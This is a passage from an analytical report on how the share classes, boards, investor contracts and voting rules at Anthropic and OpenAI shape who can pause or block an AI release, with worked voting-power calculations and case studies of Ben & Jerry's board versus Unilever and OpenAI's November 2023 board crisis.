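- an amendment that harms the rights of Class A in particular
- a change in the par value of Class A shares, a nominal amount with little practical importance
- a change in the number of Class A shares the company may issue, unless the charter waives this vote, as many charters do

The list does not include a merger, a sale of the company's assets or the end of its PBC status. Class A holders who reject a cash merger can still ask the Court of Chancery to set a fair price for their shares. They would also have some leverage if the founders tried to buy the whole company. Since 2025, Delaware law has protected such a buyout from challenge only if independent directors and a majority of the votes cast by the other shareholders approve it, or if its terms are fair.

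### Partners that own shares without votes

Class N shares have the same claim on profits as Class A shares but no vote, except where the law requires one. Anthropic describes their holders as mainly strategic business partners. At the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in Class N (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). At the offering price, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion.

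Google bought part of its stake in a $26 billion private sale alongside the public offering. The other buyers were Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Zinner notes that five of the seven already sold chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon holds 33.9% of Class N and Google 31.6%. Compared with the two companies' stakes in Anthropic as a whole, these figures imply that Class N makes up about 43% of Anthropic's shares. Leaving these shares out of the vote gives each Class A share more weight. An investment fund that owned 5% of the company through Class A shares would cast nearly 9% of the Class A votes, which would matter if the founders were deadlocked.

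The founders benefit too, because they own more than a fifth of the Class A shares, counting some options. If they voted those shares together with the Class F share, they would cast about 60% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

Amazon and Google would also control the few votes that Class N has. Suppose Anthropic proposed a charter amendment that harmed only Class N, such as removing its right to convert into Class A. A majority of Class N would have to approve it, and the two companies hold almost two thirds of the class. Neither could decide the vote alone, but together they could block the amendment.

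Class N shares generally become Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The partner can therefore offer the buyer voting rights that the partner itself never had. If Google sold its whole stake to one investment fund, the fund would hold about 19% of the Class A votes, and the founders' 50.1% would not change.

Contracts also limit how large some stakes can become. Amazon holds notes, a form of loan, that it can convert into shares only while its stake is 12% or less. The prospectus puts Amazon's stake at 14.6%, so the limit must either be based on a different share count or apply only to new conversions. Amazon could have waived the limit for the listing but chose not to. Converting all its notes would raise its stake to 23.6%. Google has a similar limit of 14.99%, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic*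 (2026).

Partners have reasons to accept shares without votes. US merger law requires advance notice of large purchases of voting shares, but not of shares that carry no vote for directors. A cloud company may also care more about selling computing power than about electing a director. Lichtenberg compares the arrangement to Microsoft's 1997 investment in Apple, which was then in financial trouble.

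### Microsoft's rights at OpenAI

After the October 2025 restructuring, Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI Group PBC, a stake worth about $135 billion. Later funding rounds have probably reduced that percentage. The stake does not let Microsoft appoint a director. Microsoft had a nonvoting observer on OpenAI's nonprofit board for some months but gave up the position in July 2024.

Most of Microsoft's special rights are in a contract. The two companies described the new terms in a joint announcement, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025):

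- Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after OpenAI reaches AGI.
- It can use OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until a panel of experts confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first.
- OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

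Under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, its nonprofit board could decide that the company had reached AGI, which would have ended Microsoft's rights to later technology. Since October 2025, an independent expert panel has had to verify such a declaration. This protects Microsoft from a declaration made only to escape the contract, but it also means that the nonprofit, which guards the mission, can no longer cut off Microsoft's access by itself.

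In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI loosened the terms further. Microsoft's licence to the models still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through other cloud companies. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap, and these payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI reaches AGI.

A licence of this kind can weaken a veto over releases. If the Foundation's safety committee stopped OpenAI from releasing a model, a partner with rights to the same model might still be able to offer it to customers. Any licence a developer grants should bar the partner from using a model while the mission guardian is holding it back.

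### Power without a vote

Partners also have informal power, which Anthropic has acknowledged as a risk. In its prospectus, the company describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It adds that they may put their own computing needs or those of Anthropic's rivals first, and may learn things about its business that help them compete.

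**Future funding** often comes with conditions. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google's funding agreement can tie payments to Anthropic's revenue and that Amazon's can tie them to computing capacity. The published contracts omit the exact targets. After the private sale, Anthropic could still request another $10 billion from Google if it met the conditions. A long pause for safety reasons might make Anthropic miss a revenue target and lose this funding when it most needed the money, even if Google never voted against the pause or objected to it.

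**Fixed bills** also make a pause expensive. Anthropic has to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Its contractual obligations total $895.4 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). These bills would be easier to pay if Anthropic stopped training new models but kept selling its existing ones, because it could use the idle chips to serve customers. Holding back a model that customers were waiting for would be harder to afford.

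Broadcom is a shareholder, supplier and lender to Anthropic. It bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares and agreed to accept up to $42 billion of chip rent in notes instead of cash. Rijo reports that the notes normally carry 9% interest, but those issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13%. On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate would add about $400 million in the first year. A lender can therefore make a troubled company's position worse without a say over its board.

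**Short contracts** give a supplier a different kind of leverage. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX provides Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. SpaceX also owns Anthropic's competitor xAI. Mediafax's *Anthropic bate recordul pentru cea mai mare listare bursieră din istorie* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent 58% of its $16.96 billion revenue on computing power in the third quarter. Three months of payments under the SpaceX contract come to $3.75 billion, equivalent to more than a third of that spending. Anthropic would struggle to replace so much capacity in 90 days.

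**Access to customers** matters too. In the first nine months of 2026, sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud companies keep a fee and can see some of Anthropic's prices and contract terms.

Cloud companies also depend on Anthropic. One that cut Anthropic off would lose a very large customer and reduce the value of its stake in the company. Anthropic also buys from several suppliers, which makes it harder for any one of them to make demands. In November 2025 it added Microsoft and Nvidia as investors and agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing capacity, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

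Zinner rightly points out that a supplier's having these rights does not show that it has used them to pressure Anthropic. But executives may avoid a decision because they expect a partner to react badly, and outsiders would see no threat. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made it easier for them to resist their board in November 2023.

### What competition authorities found

The US Federal Trade Commission examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In a January 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, it found that the cloud companies had received large stakes and, in some cases, a share of revenue. They also had rights to be consulted and some control and exclusivity rights, though these varied between the partnerships. The developers had to spend much of the money invested in them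 on their investors' cloud services.

The FTC's staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change suppliers, limit other companies' access to computing power and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners. The staff did not conclude that any of the partnerships broke the law. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it opened the inquiry, said in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic created "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

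Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked more directly at control. UK merger law recognises a level of influence below control called material influence, the ability to affect a company's commercial policy. An investor can have it without a majority of the votes.

| Partnership | CMA's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: not a merger it could investigate | Anthropic's UK revenue and the companies' combined market share were too small |
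| Google and Anthropic | November 2024: not a merger it could investigate | Google had not acquired material influence, and Anthropic's UK revenue was too small |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: not a merger it could investigate | Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 but had not moved from influence to control |

The finding on Microsoft supports the view that partners can have informal power, because Microsoft had no voting seat on OpenAI's board. The decisions on Anthropic are weaker evidence about its present position, because the CMA did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence, and it reviewed Google's partnership long before Google invested another $10 billion at the listing. None of these reviews examined whether a partner could obstruct a safety decision.

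### How many rights to give investors

Investor rights make capital easier to raise, and they can stop executives from wasting money or enriching themselves. Each right also gives its holder another way to obstruct a decision that is good for the public but costly for the company.

| Right | How it can help | How it could obstruct a safety decision |
|---|---|---|
| Regular information | Investors notice waste and self-dealing | Hardly at all, if they keep test results confidential |
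| A board seat | A director chosen by investors can question the executives | The director may vote against a pause |
| A veto over loans and new shares | The company cannot borrow recklessly or reduce investors' stakes unfairly | The company may be unable to raise money to survive a pause |
| A veto over a sale | Investors can block a bad deal | They can also block a merger with a more careful developer |
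| Funding tied to revenue | Money does not go to a failing business | Funding stops if a pause reduces revenue |

An investor's veto can stop a company from acting, but it cannot force the company to release a model. The danger comes from vetoes over the loans or new shares that would fund a delay. If a pause would use up the company's cash within six months, an investor who can block a new loan has considerable power over how long the pause lasts.

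A developer can offer investors strong protection against self-dealing and good information about the business without giving them this power. Its charter could let it borrow up to a fixed amount during a pause that the mission guardian had approved, even if investors objected. Its funding contracts could extend revenue deadlines by the length of the pause. Investors might ask for a higher return in exchange, but the developer would know the cost before it needed the money.

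### Did investors pay less for weak votes?

NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic told investors its mission might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if this hurt the share price in the near term. Demand was still strong. The company raised the price to $83 a share, from a planned range of $70 to $78, and sold 19% more shares than planned, according to Mediafax. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026), and at $88.91 on the second.

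The strong demand may reflect Anthropic's growth. Its revenue rose from $376 million in the first quarter of 2025 to almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Investors might have paid more for the same business if their shares had carried stronger votes. Before the listing, PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and said the filing could move the score to anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, the widest range of any factor it rated. One of the main uncertainties was whether the founders would keep control.

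In the private sale, the seven partners paid $83 a share for nonvoting Class N stock, the same price the public paid for Class A shares with one vote each. The equal price is only weak evidence that the partners put no value on the vote, because they could expect to sell their shares as Class A later and had business with Anthropic to protect. Google's purchase also partly replaced money it had already promised to provide.

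Comparing the prices of two share classes that differ only in their votes and trade on the same exchange can show how much investors value votes. Voting and non-voting shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, have usually traded within a few percent of each other. Alphabet's founders hold a majority of the votes, so an ordinary investor's vote can rarely change the result. The small price difference suggests that investors pay little for such votes. They might pay much more for votes that could remove a board.

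## Setting the voting rules: worked examples

A vote has value only if it can change a result, and whether it can depends on the voting rule and on how the other votes are divided. In the early years of the European Economic Community, France, West Germany and Italy each had four votes in its Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 votes. The other five countries' votes always added up to an even number, so they either reached 12 without Luxembourg or had at most 10, too few for Luxembourg's one vote to make up the difference. Luxembourg therefore had no voting power, as Numbers and Shapes' *Voting power*, a post on a mathematics blog, points out.

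### Measuring voting power

Shapley and Shubik warned in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954) that a voting system can contain a bias its designers neither intended nor noticed, and they proposed a way to find it.

Imagine that voters join the supporters of a proposal one at a time. The voter whose votes bring the total up to the threshold is pivotal, because she turns a losing group into a winning one. Her Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all possible orders in which this happens:

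index = orders in which the voter is pivotal ÷ all possible orders

Four voters can join in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Each order has exactly one pivotal voter, so the voters' indices add up to 1.

XYZ Homework's online textbook *Math in Society* uses the example of a group whose members have 6, 4, 3 and 2 votes and need 8. In one order, the member with 3 votes joins first, followed by those with 4 and 2, so the running total is 3, 7 and then 9. The member with the fewest votes is pivotal in that order because their 2 votes bring the total past 8.

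### Four groups of shareholders

Suppose a developer has 100 votes. Investors hold 40, founders 25, employees 20 and business partners 15, and each group votes as a unit. The table lists every combination of groups that can win with 51 votes and shows which of them could still win if the threshold were 67.

| Supporters | Votes | Win at 51? | Win at 67? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors and founders | 65 | Yes | No |
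| Investors and employees | 60 | Yes | No |
| Investors and partners | 55 | Yes | No |
| Founders, employees and partners | 60 | Yes | No |
| Investors, founders and employees | 85 | Yes | Yes |
| Investors, founders and partners | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Investors, employees and partners | 75 | Yes | Yes |
| All four | 100 | Yes | Yes |

With a quota of 51, the investors are pivotal if they join second or third. If they join first, they have only 40 votes, and if they join last, the others already have 60. All four places are equally likely, so their index is 1/2. The other three groups are interchangeable, since any of them can complete a majority with the investors and all three are needed to win without them. Each has an index of 1/6, so the founders, with 25 votes, have no more power than the partners, with 15.

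At 67, the investors are pivotal if they join third or last, so their index is still 1/2 and the others' is still 1/6. But the investors now need two allies to pass a proposal instead of one, and nothing can pass without them, whereas at 51 the other three groups could outvote them. If the board proposed a charter amendment requiring outside safety tests and only the investors objected, the amendment would pass at 51 and fail at 67.

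The other widely used measure, which John Banzhaf published in 1965, does change. It counts how often a voter is critical, meaning that a winning group would lose without that voter. At 51 it gives the same fractions as the Shapley–Shubik index. At 67 the investors are critical in all four winning groups and each of the others in two, which gives the investors 4 of the 10 critical positions, or 2/5. Their share of power by this measure falls even though they gain a veto. A designer should read the list of winning groups before relying on either number.

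Small transfers of shares can also shift power substantially. If the partners sold five votes to the founders, the investors and partners together would have 50 votes, one short of the 51 needed for a majority. The partners' index would halve to 1/12, and the founders' and employees' would rise to 1/4 each. The investors' index would fall from 1/2 to 5/12, even though they had sold no shares. The calculation is worth repeating for any sale the company expects, such as employees selling shares after a listing.

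### A seven-seat board

Suppose a board of seven directors needs four votes to act. Three directors always vote together, another three always vote together, and the seventh votes independently. Any two blocs can win together, but none can win alone. Whichever bloc joins second is pivotal, so each has an index of 1/3, and the single director has as much power as either bloc of three.

Anthropic's board seems to have had this shape since the listing, with the seventh seat under shared control. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* describes the seventh director's vote as potentially tie-breaking. The rule for filling that seat can matter more than the rules for any other:

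| Rule for the seventh seat | Likely result | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| One side chooses alone | That side has four votes | That side has all of it |
| Both sides must agree, and they do | A director acceptable to both | 1/3 for each bloc and 1/3 for the seventh director |
| Both sides must agree, and they don't | Six directors, split three to three | 1/2 each, and neither side can pass anything alone |

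A side that gives up its sole right to fill its fourth seat therefore loses two thirds of its power by this measure. The rule for removing directors matters just as much, because a director whom one side can dismiss may vote with that side to keep her seat.

Attendance also changes the result. If one member of a three-director bloc misses a meeting, the six who attend still need four votes. The full bloc of three then has a veto, and its index doubles to 2/3. The other bloc and the seventh director have 1/6 each.

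These figures assume that directors vote in blocs, but directors may not, because they hear the same presentations and can persuade each other. If all seven decided independently, each would have an index of 1/7.

A mixed case is more worrying for a mission guardian. Suppose one side's three directors always vote together while the other four judge each question for themselves. The bloc is pivotal if it joins second, third or fourth, which happens in three fifths of the orders. Its index is therefore 3/5, while the four independent directors have 1/10 each, or 2/5 together. A trust that chooses directors for their independence could be at this disadvantage if the opposing three include executives who work together every day. The trust could reduce this disadvantage by having its directors meet without executives before a vote on a major release.

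### A share that always carries 50.1%

Anthropic's founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. If everyone else has V votes, the number of votes the share needs is:

votes of the special share = V × 0.501 ÷ 0.499

Libnanews reports that Anthropic's charter sets the share's weight on the date the company chooses for each vote. The next table compares this adjusting share with one that has a fixed number of votes, assuming the company then sells 2 billion new shares with one vote each.

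| Votes held by others | Adjusting share | Its percentage | Fixed share | Its percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10.04 billion | 50.1% | 10.04 billion | 50.1% |
| 12 billion | 12.05 billion | 50.1% | 10.04 billion | 45.6% |

The holder of the fixed share loses the majority, while the holder of the adjusting share keeps it no matter how many shares the company sells. Meta needed a new class of non-voting shares to get a similar result for Mark Zuckerberg.

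An adjusting share removes one of the usual limits on a founder, who with ordinary supervoting shares has to weigh each sale of new voting shares against the loss of control. That could help the mission, because the company could sell shares to pay for a long pause without giving outsiders control. It could equally help the company finance a race with competitors.

If the founders vote together and a decision needs a simple majority, their share is pivotal in every order and has an index of 1. The other 49.9% of the votes have no power, and raising the special share to 90% would not change that.

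A two-thirds threshold would change the result, because the special share would then need support from about a third of the Class A votes. The founders' Class A shares bring them to about 61% of the total vote, based on figures in Financial Express, so they would need roughly one in seven of everyone else's votes. A developer that wanted public shareholders to have some say over a sale could set a higher threshold for that decision and keep a simple majority for routine matters.

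The index can also measure each founder's power when the seven vote on how to use the share, a decision that requires four votes. If they vote independently, each has an index of 1/7 on general shareholder matters. If two of them, such as the Amodei siblings, always voted together, the pair's combined index would rise from 2/7 to 1/3, and each of the other five would have 2/15. The gain is small because the pair would still need two more votes.

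### An 85% threshold for ending a special right

A company may let shareholders end a guardian's powers with at least 85% of the votes. Any holder of more than 15% can then block the change.

A shareholder with exactly 15% of the votes cannot block a decision. In the company with four groups of shareholders, the investors, founders and employees together have exactly the 85 votes needed to pass one. Each of these three groups can block, so each has an index of 1/3, while the partners' 15 votes give them no power. If the partners bought one vote from any other group, they would have a veto too, and all four groups would have an index of 1/4.

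Non-voting shares make the threshold harder to interpret. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares and a charity that supports the guardian owns 120 of them. If every share carries a vote, the charity has 12% of the votes and cannot block. If 300 of the other shares carry no vote, the charity has 120 of 700 votes, or about 17%, and can block. A supplier that owned those 300 shares could not vote with the charity or against it, although it would own more than twice as much of the company.

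The charity could lose its veto without selling anything. If the supplier sold its 300 shares and they gained votes on the sale, as Anthropic's Class N shares generally do, the charity would be back to 12%. A guardian that depends on a friendly shareholder should count votes that could appear later as well as existing ones. Requiring the guardian's own consent would be a better safeguard because it does not depend on who trades shares.

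Shareholders who don't vote also affect the outcome. If a threshold applies to all outstanding votes and holders of a fifth of them don't take part, a proposal could fail even though everyone who voted supported it. In a company with many small shareholders, this makes a special right very hard to end, even for a good reason.

Anthropic's pre-listing charter shows why a designer has to read the whole clause. According to ailabwatch, changing the Trust's position took 75% of the votes until November 2025 and 85% after that, so the stake needed to block a change in that vote fell from just over 25% to just over 15%. But a shareholder with 16% could not be sure of protecting the Trust, because the charter also allowed the same change through separate votes by the founders and the preferred shareholders.

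Either route also needed the approval of at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven, that means six directors, so any two could block the change. Once the Trust had elected a majority of the board, this requirement probably protected it better than the shareholder thresholds did. But the requirement applied only to changes to the charter, not to the trust agreement.

### Stopping an action, starting one or gaining time

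A charter can divide power by percentages, and it can also give someone a veto, a separate class vote, a casting vote or a right to delay.

| Device | Can it stop an action? | Can it start one? | How much time does it gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto held by one body | Yes | No | As long as the holder refuses |
| Separate class vote | Yes, if too few of the class agree | No | Until enough of the class agree |
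| Casting vote | Rarely matters, because a tie usually defeats a proposal anyway | Yes, if the vote is tied | None |
| Mandatory delay | No | No | A fixed period |

The United Nations Security Council shows how much power a veto can give. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen members' votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it. The Shapley–Shubik index is about 19.6% for each permanent member and less than 0.2% for each of the others, a ratio of about 105 to 1. But a permanent member still needs eight other votes to pass anything.

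The usefulness of a veto to a mission guardian therefore depends on what happens if nobody acts. A guardian with a veto can stop a release by refusing consent. But training continues unless someone stops it, so a guardian cannot use a veto to pause it. A guardian also cannot use a veto to dismiss a chief executive, who stays in the job unless someone acts.

A designer can sometimes solve this by changing the default. The charter could require the guardian's consent for every training run above a certain size, and make that consent expire after six months. The guardian could then cause a pause by not renewing its consent. But useful work might stop because the trustees failed to meet or couldn't agree, so the charter would need a short grace period and a way to fill vacancies quickly.

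A **separate class vote** is a veto shared among everyone who holds a certain kind of share. It can give power to people with few or no general votes. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic's founders and employees must act together to overrule the Trust. If each group votes as a unit, each has an index of 1/2 on that question, although the employees' special shares carry no general vote. The weakness of a class vote is that the membership of the class can change. Holders can sell transferable shares to people with different aims, and the company can issue more shares of that class to friendly buyers unless the charter sets a limit. A named guardian's veto is safer in both respects but depends on fewer people's judgement.

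A **casting vote** gives one side the power to act. On a board divided three to three, each side has an index of 1/2 and can block the other. If the chief executive can break ties, the chief executive's side has an index of 1. Anthropic's old charter had such a rule while the board was down to six members. The rule can still matter on a board with an odd number of seats, since a director may be absent or recused over a conflict of interest. For a dangerous release, having no casting vote would be safer, because a tie would leave the model unreleased. For a pause, the charter could give the casting vote to a director the guardian chose.

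A **mandatory delay** is useful mainly if the party given the extra time has some other power to use during it. Under its old charter, Anthropic had to give the Trust five calendar days' notice before a transfer of shares carrying at least half of the votes. Trustees could call the directors in five days, but would struggle to find and appoint new ones. ailabwatch would have preferred notice for transfers of as little as 2%, but was unsure about the drawbacks.

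Thirty days might be enough to commission an independent test or replace a director. In the earlier example, delaying the model cost the company $3 billion. If that delay lasted six months and the cost built up evenly, a 30-day delay would cost about $0.5 billion. Investors may accept a 30-day delay more easily than a permanent veto. The charter should also limit how often the guardian can renew a delay, because unlimited renewals would amount to a veto.

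### What the index leaves out

The Shapley–Shubik index gives equal weight to every order in which voters could join a coalition, so it describes the rules and does not predict how people will behave. On the board with blocs of three, three and one, the seventh director has an index of 1/3 regardless of how the others vote. In practice, she decides every question if the two large blocs always disagree and none if they always agree.

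The index also ignores the agenda. Suppose that board has three options for a new model and ranks them as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' bloc | Release now | Test further, then release | Cancel |
| Trust's bloc | Test further, then release | Cancel | Release now |
| Seventh director | Cancel | Release now | Test further, then release |

The seventh director doubts that the model is worth selling, but thinks a late release would be the worst outcome. If the board first chooses between immediate release and further tests, immediate release wins but then loses to cancellation. If it first chooses between further tests and cancellation, the tests win but then lose to immediate release. If it first chooses between cancellation and immediate release, cancellation wins but then loses to further tests. So if the directors vote for the option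 they prefer each time, the chair can get any of the three results by choosing the order of the votes, even though all the blocs have equal voting power. Anthropic's chair is Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, according to Financial Express.

Information can matter as much as the agenda, because a misleading report could lead the seventh director to cast the deciding vote for a release she would otherwise have opposed. A designer who gives someone a pivotal vote should also give her the right to see the original test results and question the people who ran the tests.

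The calculation leaves out informal power. OpenAI's directors had enough votes to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but most of those who removed him left the board when he returned, as Stokel-Walker recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026).

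## Two ways mission control has failed

The boards of OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream company, both said they were protecting a mission, and both ended up further from what they wanted. OpenAI's directors lost to employees and a business partner who had no votes on the board. Ben & Jerry's independent directors lost to the company's owner, which could not dismiss them but controlled the business their decisions depended on.

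### The bargain at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and made progressive causes part of the business. By 1999 the company's shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak. The consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000 and, to secure the deal, agreed that a mostly independent board would protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. As far as Fried and Reiter know, no company had previously let self-appointed guardians override its owner for the sake of a mission.

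The board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, one of them with the chief executive. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who chose the chair and their own successors. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked for it.

The agreements divided power by subject:

- The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and for the "essential integrity" of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the Ben & Jerry's trademark in a way that it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. It also decided which charities received the company's donations.
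- Unilever chose the chief executive, after consulting one or two directors. It had primary responsibility for finance, operations and everything the agreements did not give to the board.

Some decisions belonged to both. For example, a licence to make ice cream abroad is a commercial contract and also a use of the brand.

The arrangement worked tolerably for two decades. According to the board, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected. Ben & Jerry's also released flavours in support of climate action and Black Lives Matter. Directors with secure seats can evidently change some of an owner's decisions. But tensions were frequent in private, and the directors sometimes considered suing.

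### The decision on the West Bank

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and his licence also covered territory that Israel has occupied since 1967. From about 2014, activists urged the board to end sales there. In July 2020 the board told management to plan to end sales in Israeli settlements, and in October an amended licence excluded the occupied territory. Zinger kept selling there. Fried and Reiter think he had little choice, because Israeli law forbids companies from discriminating between customers by location.

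On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence at the end of 2022, because sales in the occupied territory were inconsistent with its values. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added that the company would stay in Israel through a different arrangement. The board, which had not agreed to that statement, told NBC News that the announcement did not reflect its position and accused Unilever of breaking the acquisition agreement.

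More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or dealing with companies that boycott Israel. At least six states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and New York's fund held $111 million of its shares. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the total holdings at almost $1 billion. Unilever was worth about $150 billion, so they were less than 1% of the company. Zinger sued, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation.

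The damage to Unilever's share price is harder to measure. Fried and Reiter report that the company lost almost $10 billion in value within a very short period, while Gioino gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever also published disappointing results in July 2021, and in January 2022 it tried and failed to buy the consumer health business of the drug company GSK, a bid that investors disliked. Fried and Reiter point out that Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, resigned during the dispute, but the failed bid is at least as good an explanation.

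### How Unilever got round the board

The board had wanted to end Zinger's licence, but in June 2022 Unilever settled with him. The settlement left him owning the local business, with permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the occupied territory under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

The board sued Unilever the next month, claiming the transfer broke the 2000 agreements. The two sides settled in December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups and, after a later amendment, $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, was to choose the groups, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Unilever rejected her first choices, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found its refusal reasonable. The board sued again that November, accusing Unilever of withholding payments and blocking statements about Gaza. Unilever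 denied censoring the company.

Fried and Reiter argue that the 2021 decision was outside the board's powers. They say the company's historical mission covered causes such as sustainability, support for nonprofits and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and that its articles of incorporation described that mission as "nonpartisan". But the same articles include a promise to eliminate injustices in "local, national and international communities", which gives the board a reasonable answer. The 2022 settlement left the question undecided.

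### New rules under Magnum

Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum then got rid of the independent directors, which Unilever had not done in 25 years.

Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws. A new rule limited independent directors to nine years and counted the years they had already served, so Mittal and two others had to leave. Another rule required directors to sign Magnum's code of business conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, which left only the owner's two appointees on the board.

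The 2000 agreements specified who could remove a director but did not stop the owner from changing who was eligible to serve. A mission guardian needs a veto over changes to its members' terms, qualifications and codes of conduct, as well as over their removal. Otherwise, the owner can empty the board without formally dismissing anyone.

The former directors sued and have mostly lost so far. On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He found that the merger agreement did not let the independent directors sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments in their own names. But when he ruled, they had been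 off the board for about seven months, and Magnum was free to look for replacements.

Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and announced a plan to replace its charitable foundation. The directors have experience in areas such as civil rights, environmental justice and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). Cohen objected that the company had added them improperly, but a spokesperson said the appointments complied with the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

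Magnum has also accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory behaviour, as Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports. She is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Both companies want the court to dismiss her case.

It is too early to say whether the social mission has survived. In September 2026 Cohen complained that the brand was shying away from criticising the Trump administration. The company responded by listing recent campaigns on issues including immigration enforcement and voting rights, according to Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026). Both could be right, because an owner can welcome activism that helps sales while avoiding activism that would lose it money.

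Cohen and Greenfield no longer rely on an independent board to protect the mission. In October they were exploring a deal to move Ben & Jerry's from Magnum to an employee stock ownership plan, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*. Magnum replied that the brand was not for sale.

Unilever and the directors could have seen several warning signs before July 2021:

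- **Overlapping powers.** The agreements had no quick way to decide whether a dispute was about the business or the mission.
- **Self-selection.** The first independent directors came from the company's old board. They and their successors could choose people with very different priorities, and Unilever could not object.
- **A failed compromise.** The 2020 licence change was supposed to end sales in the occupied territory but not in Israel. Zinger's continued sales showed that this would probably not work under Israeli law.
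- **Costs that fell on someone else.** The state laws already existed, so a backlash against Unilever was predictable. Unilever's shareholders would pay for it, and they had no say over the directors.

### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit still fully controlled the company that built its models, and the company had advised investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation".

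The board had six members. Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, did not work for OpenAI. Sutskever and these three made up a majority.

On Friday, November 17, they dismissed Altman as chief executive and director in a video call. They said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which had committed up to $13 billion to OpenAI, received only a few minutes' notice.

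Microsoft publicly supported the new leadership that day but privately pressed for Altman's return, as did the investment firm Thrive Capital and other investors. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. This may have been legally correct, but it was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

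The board had made Mira Murati interim chief executive on Friday. On Sunday it replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues for a new AI research team.

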